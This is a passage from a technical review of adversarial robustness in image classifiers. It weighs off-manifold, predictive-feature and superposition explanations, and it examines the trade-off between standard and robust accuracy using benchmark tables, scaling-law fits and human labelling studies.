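If σ_off is a twentieth of σ_on, the off-manifold weights need about 400 times as many steps as the on-manifold weights. The loss has high curvature in directions where the data vary a lot and is nearly flat in the others. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and it must be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, so progress in the flat directions is slow.

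A second theorem shows why this is easy to miss. Training quickly reduces the loss to about ν·ln 2, the loss of a classifier that guesses where the on-manifold features overlap and is right elsewhere, and only the remaining improvement is slow. With ten on-manifold features and 2k/l = 0.4, ν is about 0.0001, so the loss is close to zero long before the network has learned the off-manifold features.

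A small example shows how this makes a classifier fragile. Suppose one on-manifold feature ranges from −0.2 to 0.8 for class A and from −0.8 to 0.2 for class B, and one off-manifold feature is 0.05 for class A and −0.05 for class B. The most robust boundary ignores the on-manifold feature and stays 0.05 from every input. A classifier that weights the off-manifold feature only five times as heavily as the on-manifold one also classifies every input correctly, but its boundary slants through the gap between the classes and comes within 0.01 of some inputs. If the on-manifold ranges did not overlap, a classifier could separate the classes without the off-manifold feature.

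The theorem probably overstates the delay. Its bound depends on how much a feature varies within each class, so the bound is infinite in this example, where the off-manifold feature has a single value per class. But the curvature of the loss depends on the feature's mean square, which includes the gap between the classes. At the start of training, the curvature is about 70 times smaller for the off-manifold feature than for the other feature, so the model can learn it, but slowly.

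According to the theory, ordinary training should eventually produce robust networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Haldar and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 passes through the data, although the loss was near zero after about ten. Robust accuracy kept rising, and it rose faster with an approximate second-order method, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. With that method, it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, did not improve.

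The CIFAR-10 figure is surprisingly high, since an earlier adversarially trained network reached 47% and ordinary networks usually score 0%. Haldar and colleagues tested their networks only with attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. When a network is extremely confident, that gradient can become too small for the computer to represent, and the attack then fails even if adversarial examples exist nearby. Testing with attacks that do not use this gradient would show how much of the robustness is real.

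The theory also suggests why adversarial training works. Perturbing the training inputs makes the off-manifold features vary more, which speeds up learning in those directions. But the theory explains little about entanglement because its models are linear. On the two spirals, position along the manifold separates the classes completely, but no linear classifier can use it.

### How much of the input space a network assigns to a class

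Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all inputs a network assigns to a class with confidence above 0.9. To sample this set for the class "cat", they started from an image of random noise and changed it step by step in the direction that most increased the probability of "cat", until the confidence passed 0.9. They repeated this from many random starts.

They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is the nearest-neighbour method that they also use for natural images. The other is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal components, then

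participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is m. The results for CIFAR-10, per class, were:

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Confident region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

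Across 18 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to at least 71%, higher robust accuracy went with lower-dimensional class regions. Samples from these regions in ordinary networks look like pure noise. In one of the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140, produced a few recognisable deer, dogs and horses. High-dimensional regions also occur with larger images. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had participation ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528.

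Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the high dimension of these regions causes adversarial examples, because a region that extends in almost every direction comes close to every image. They support this by modeling the region as a randomly placed ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation at ε = 8/255. In this model, high dimension alone therefore does not produce adversarial examples at the usual radius.

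If a network's output is continuous, any input with a confidence above 0.9 can change slightly in every direction and stay above 0.9. The region of such inputs therefore has the full ambient dimension, even for a perfectly robust classifier. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, which depends on the sampling method. If tiny changes are enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, whose participation ratio is close to 3,072. Part of the correlation between the participation ratio and robustness may therefore reflect how far the noise images had to move.

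The measurements still show that ordinary networks confidently label enormous numbers of inputs that are far from any natural image. This fits the off-manifold explanation, but a correlation across 18 networks does not establish that shrinking these confidently labeled regions would make a network robust.

### Photographs have no known manifold

The clearest experiments use artificial images because nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and image compression leave small distortions, so it is often unclear whether a slightly altered photograph is still a natural one. Researchers can train a generative model and treat its outputs as the manifold, but if the model produces unrealistic images, an attack that seems to stay on the manifold may leave it. An attack can also seem to leave the manifold when it hasn't, because the model cannot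 produce some realistic images. Defences that move each input back to a learned manifold before classifying it have a poor record, which Kindermans and Staats attribute to the difficulty of learning the manifold well.

Experiments with approximate manifolds mostly agree with those on artificial data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) compares attacks along and away from an estimated manifold of CIFAR-10 images. The off-manifold examples were much closer to the original image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly farther from it than those of an unrestricted attack. The off-manifold perturbations looked like noise around the object, while an on-manifold attack that turned a plane into a bird recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. *GeoDetect* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the image embeddings of a CLIP model, which attacks move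 in directions in which the embeddings of unperturbed images rarely vary.

On-manifold errors still occur. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on-manifold attacks are also powerful, and that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold attacks. *NatADiff* (2025) used a generative model to make natural-looking images that ImageNet classifiers get wrong. In the classifier's internal representation, these images formed clusters between the true class and the wrong one. Errors caused by close or overlapping classes would fall there, but the generated images need not be within a small radius of any given photograph.

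### Attacks that use predictive features

A rival explanation is that attacks exploit real patterns in the data that people cannot see. The main evidence is an experiment in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (Ilyas et al., 2019). The researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. Yet a second network trained on this set did better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

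Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. The method looks for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still give the right label. The results in the maximum norm at ε = 8/255 were:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
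| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on real test images after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Both kinds of adversarial example thus exist around the same images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed predictive features cause all adversarial examples. In their view, removing the other examples would not solve the problem as long as networks use fragile features.

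*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the relabelling experiment differently. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. Features that share units interfere slightly, and an adversary can activate many of them at once so that the interference adds up. Perturbations then carry traces of features that are useful in other contexts, even if those features are not fragile in the data. In small models with 100 features and 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a model more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They have only indirect evidence for a real image network, because nobody can yet control superposition there.

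An attack can use a predictive feature and still leave the data manifold. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of 0.01 in cat pictures and −0.01 in dog pictures. An adversary who sets it to −0.05 in a cat picture is using a real difference between the classes, but no natural picture has that value. Even at −0.01, the altered picture combines a cat's shape with a dog's texture, which may never occur in nature. A classifier that ignored the texture would resist this attack, though it might lose some standard accuracy.

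## What the trade-off looks like in trained networks

Robust networks still classify unperturbed images less accurately than ordinary networks do. The size of this loss is not enough to identify its cause, but any part of it that more data or better training removes is not inherent in the images.

### The best accuracies so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* compares 186 of its robust networks with ordinary ones. When the comparison appeared in July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports higher accuracies than any network in the comparison. The table gives that result, the most robust RobustBench network for every other setting,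 and the best standard accuracy of any ordinary network. Radii are in the maximum norm unless stated otherwise.

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

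One figure caption in *VanillaBench* gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its text and tables contradict this.

Part of the difference in standard accuracy comes from network design, because the best ordinary networks use different designs from those researchers usually train for robustness. Where the ordinary accuracy of the same design is known, robust networks lose an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.0 at the Euclidean radius, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For other designs, the benchmark substitutes a similar one, which is less reliable. For example, it puts the best CIFAR-100 network 20.2 points below its substitute, but the 95.34% it uses as the substitute's accuracy is that design's score on CIFAR-10.

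The benchmark also tracks the average standard accuracy of robust networks by year of publication:

| Year | CIFAR-10, robust networks | Behind best ordinary | ImageNet, robust networks | Behind best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 6.4 points | – | – |
| 2019 | 87.0% | 12.4 | 62.6% | 25.0 points |
| 2020 | 84.6% | 14.9 | 60.3% | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.4% | 11.1 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 72.6% | 18.4 |
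| 2023 | 93.2% | 6.3 | 75.9% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 8.1 | 77.4% | 13.7 |

The gap on ImageNet has halved since 2020. On CIFAR-10, the gap for 2018 is misleadingly small because it was calculated using 93.6% as the accuracy of that year's best ordinary network, although the benchmark itself lists 96.0% for a design from 2016. The yearly averages also don't show how much more robust the networks have become. At the same radius, the best network of 2024 is 14 points better in standard accuracy and 33 points better in robust accuracy than the one that Tsipras and colleagues trained adversarially in 2018. The CIFAR-10 images have not changed, so they cannot have forced the accuracy losses of 2018.

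### Smoothness and generalisation

In 2020 Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between the classes, so they attributed the trade-off to training methods. They suspected that these methods either failed to make networks smooth enough or produced robustness that did not carry over to new images.

To measure smoothness, they searched the perturbation ball around each test image for the point that maximised

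(total change in the network's outputs) / (distance from the image)

and averaged the results. This estimates the local Lipschitz constant. They compared several training methods, including TRADES, which a group led by Hongyang Zhang introduced in 2019. TRADES trains on unperturbed images but adds a penalty for the largest change in the network's output within each perturbation ball. A parameter β sets the weight of that penalty, so a higher β favours smoothness over standard accuracy.

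On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, Yang and colleagues obtained these results with a ten-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 29 | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial | 26 | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
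| TRADES, β = 6 | 13 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Robust networks were much smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness alone did not guarantee high robust accuracy. The gradient penalty made a network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, yet its robust accuracy was only half as high. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. The network resisted attacks on nearly all the images it had seen, but on fewer than half of the new ones.

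Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that a network relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the test accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% on unperturbed images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% on unperturbed images.

Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10. With β = 6, it reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but raised robust accuracy on test images by only 3.7 points. Most of the reduction came from the network becoming less robust on the training images. For plain adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images. The highest standard accuracy of any robust network with dropout was 86.4%, more than seven points below ordinary training.

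Later work supports the claim that poor generalisation caused much of the loss, although the remedy that worked was more data and larger networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large network on the original CIFAR-10 images and about 300 million distinct synthetic ones. It reached 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. They kept the TRADES loss and a standard network design, so the improvement did not come from a new objective or architecture.

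Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, dispute this diagnosis and conclude that the trade-off is intrinsic to the input space. They argue that wide gaps between classes are not enough, because a new image may be far from every training image of its own class and closer to one of another class. Their stricter condition, alignment, requires the distance between classes to be greater than the distance between any two images of the same class. When it holds, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors. Alignment fails on CIFAR-10, where the closest classes are 0.21 apart in the maximum norm, while images within one class can be 1.0 apart.

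Alignment is sufficient for accuracy but not necessary, so that conclusion does not follow. Two classes that lie on long parallel line segments with a narrow gap between them violate alignment badly, yet a straight boundary along the middle of the gap is accurate and robust to perturbations of up to half the gap's width. In the maximum norm, two images are 1.0 apart whenever a single colour value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, which is common among photographs of any class. The failure of alignment shows that pixel distances between images are a poor guide to class when examples are scarce.

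### A scaling law with a plateau

Since more data and larger networks helped so much, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far they could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, almost always using each image once. The images came from generators of different quality, which they measured by a score for how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones. For images of perfect quality, their formula for the loss on attacked test images is

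loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Poorer images raise both B and E, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their quality.

The computation needed for training is also predictable, at about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the network's size and D is the number of training images. With good synthetic images, it is best to increase N and D at about the same rate. The leading method at the time used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

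The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. By this estimate, even unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images would leave about one image in ten vulnerable. Matching the estimated human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network in the study needed.

The plateau is an extrapolation, since none of their networks exceeded 75% under attack, and it applies only to one family of networks trained in one way. E includes all the error that larger networks of this kind and more images would not remove, including error caused by the TRADES loss, the network design or the ten-step attack used in training. The plateau therefore does not prove that the data impose a limit. But the measured 73.7% at 8/255 is above Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% for a quarter of that radius.

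Results on ImageNet show no sign of levelling off yet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and colleagues made large-scale adversarial training affordable by starting with small versions of the images and weak attacks, then finishing briefly with larger images and stronger attacks. Web images have captions but no class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption. These are some of their results under a 20-step attack at 4/255:

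| Network and training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, 1.3 million images | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Same network and training length, with a further 13 million images | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Same images, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Larger network, about 1.3 billion web images, much longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Both accuracies rose at every step. In the second row, the network and the length of training stayed the same, so the improvement came from more varied images alone. This is consistent with limited data causing part of the trade-off. The gap to ordinary training may not close, though, because ordinary networks also improve with more data.

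*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that, on average, ten times as much training data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, while a network ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images outperformed others trained on far more images. The study covers natural distortions of images and attacks made without access to the network's internals, so its figures do not carry over to perturbations within a fixed radius.

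### How people classify the attacked images

Robust accuracy cannot reach 100% if some attacked images no longer show the class on their label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. They also rated their confidence as high or low.

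On average, the people classified roughly 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 about 44%. If we assume that people would also classify correctly every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the predicted plateau, but it only weakly confirms the prediction, because the attacks were designed to fool a network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower the human figure. The people also did about 25 percentage points better on the originals but still got about 11% of them wrong, so almost a third of their error rate on the attacked images would have occurred without an attack.

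Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid, some of which no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network.

The 280 images suggest that some classes are close together. Each lies within 8/255 of a test photograph, much less than the gap of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured between training images, yet most viewers assigned it to a different class. If these images were about as likely to occur as the original photographs, they would force a trade-off. But they make up less than 3% of the test set, only three people judged them, and nobody knows how likely they are to occur naturally.

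At least some of the labellers still saw the original class in the other 1,902 attacked images, which account for 72% of the network's failures. Excluding the invalid images, whose labels no longer fit, would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, but most of its errors would remain. Training or a lack of data is therefore more likely to explain most of the failures than a conflict between labels.

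### Similar classes and the shape of the boundary

If closeness between classes caused most of the trade-off, robust training should reduce accuracy most on similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Overall accuracy cannot show this because it averages over classes. The difference between datasets fits this explanation. At the same radius, robust networks are less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design by 14.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The classes in CIFAR-100 are more alike, but each also has only a tenth as many images, so a shortage of data could explain the difference equally well. A better test would compare the accuracy lost on each class while keeping the number of images per class the same.

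Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly, and searched for the shortest change to each image that altered the predicted class. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions.

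They recorded which class the network predicted on the far side of the boundary in each direction. Entropy, which is higher when these classes are more evenly distributed, rose after adversarial training from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats, from 1.51 to 1.82 for dogs and from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer. It fell only for birds and ships. Neighbouring classes thus became less closely related to what the image shows.

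This is mild evidence against the idea that a few pairs of similar classes set the limit. Adversarial training pushes boundaries away from the training images, but it cannot push a boundary far towards a class that really is close. If dogs were the main obstacle for cat images, dogs should make up a larger share of the nearby classes after training, and the entropy should fall. But the sample is small and excludes every image the networks misclassified, which is where the loss of standard accuracy would appear.

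Distances to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. An ordinary network therefore has nearby errors in many directions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. The changes needed to reach the boundary became visible to people at about the twentieth direction for the robust network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

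Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends in each direction. Adversarial training made it flatter, both near attacked images and between pairs of test images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did. On this evidence, a robust boundary need not bend more sharply near the data than an ordinary one. But it may not be simpler overall, because a boundary can be nearly flat at each measured point and still take many turns elsewhere. Kienitz and colleagues found more complex boundaries in leading robust models.

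### Gentler training near the boundary

*Robust Alignment* starts from the view that adversarial training makes the decision boundary needlessly complex. Images that a very small attack can push into another class contribute little to robustness, so Wang and colleagues train on weaker perturbations of them. They use one reduced radius for all of these images, rather than fitting a separate radius to each image as some methods do.

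They also add a consistency requirement. Take two altered versions of the same training image, a and b, such as different crops, and let a′ and b′ be the attacked versions of these. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the training penalises the difference between

g(λa′ + (1 − λ)b′) and λg(a) + (1 − λ)g(b),

where g gives the network's class probabilities. The prediction for a mixture of attacked images should match the same mixture of the predictions for the unattacked ones. This lets the network's output change gradually with the input, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training instead forces the network to treat different inputs as identical, which harms its accuracy on new images.

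They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both on its own and as an addition to a stronger existing method, ReBAT:

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Best earlier consistency method | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment with a different loss | 79.7% | 47.5% |
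| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with Robust Alignment | 82.8% | 51.7% |

The method improves both standard and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, which therefore had not reached the limit set by the images. But the gains are small. The lead over the earlier consistency method is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and changing the loss lowers standard accuracy by four percentage points. The best version of the method trails the large network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images, by 11 percentage points in standard accuracy and 22 in robust accuracy.
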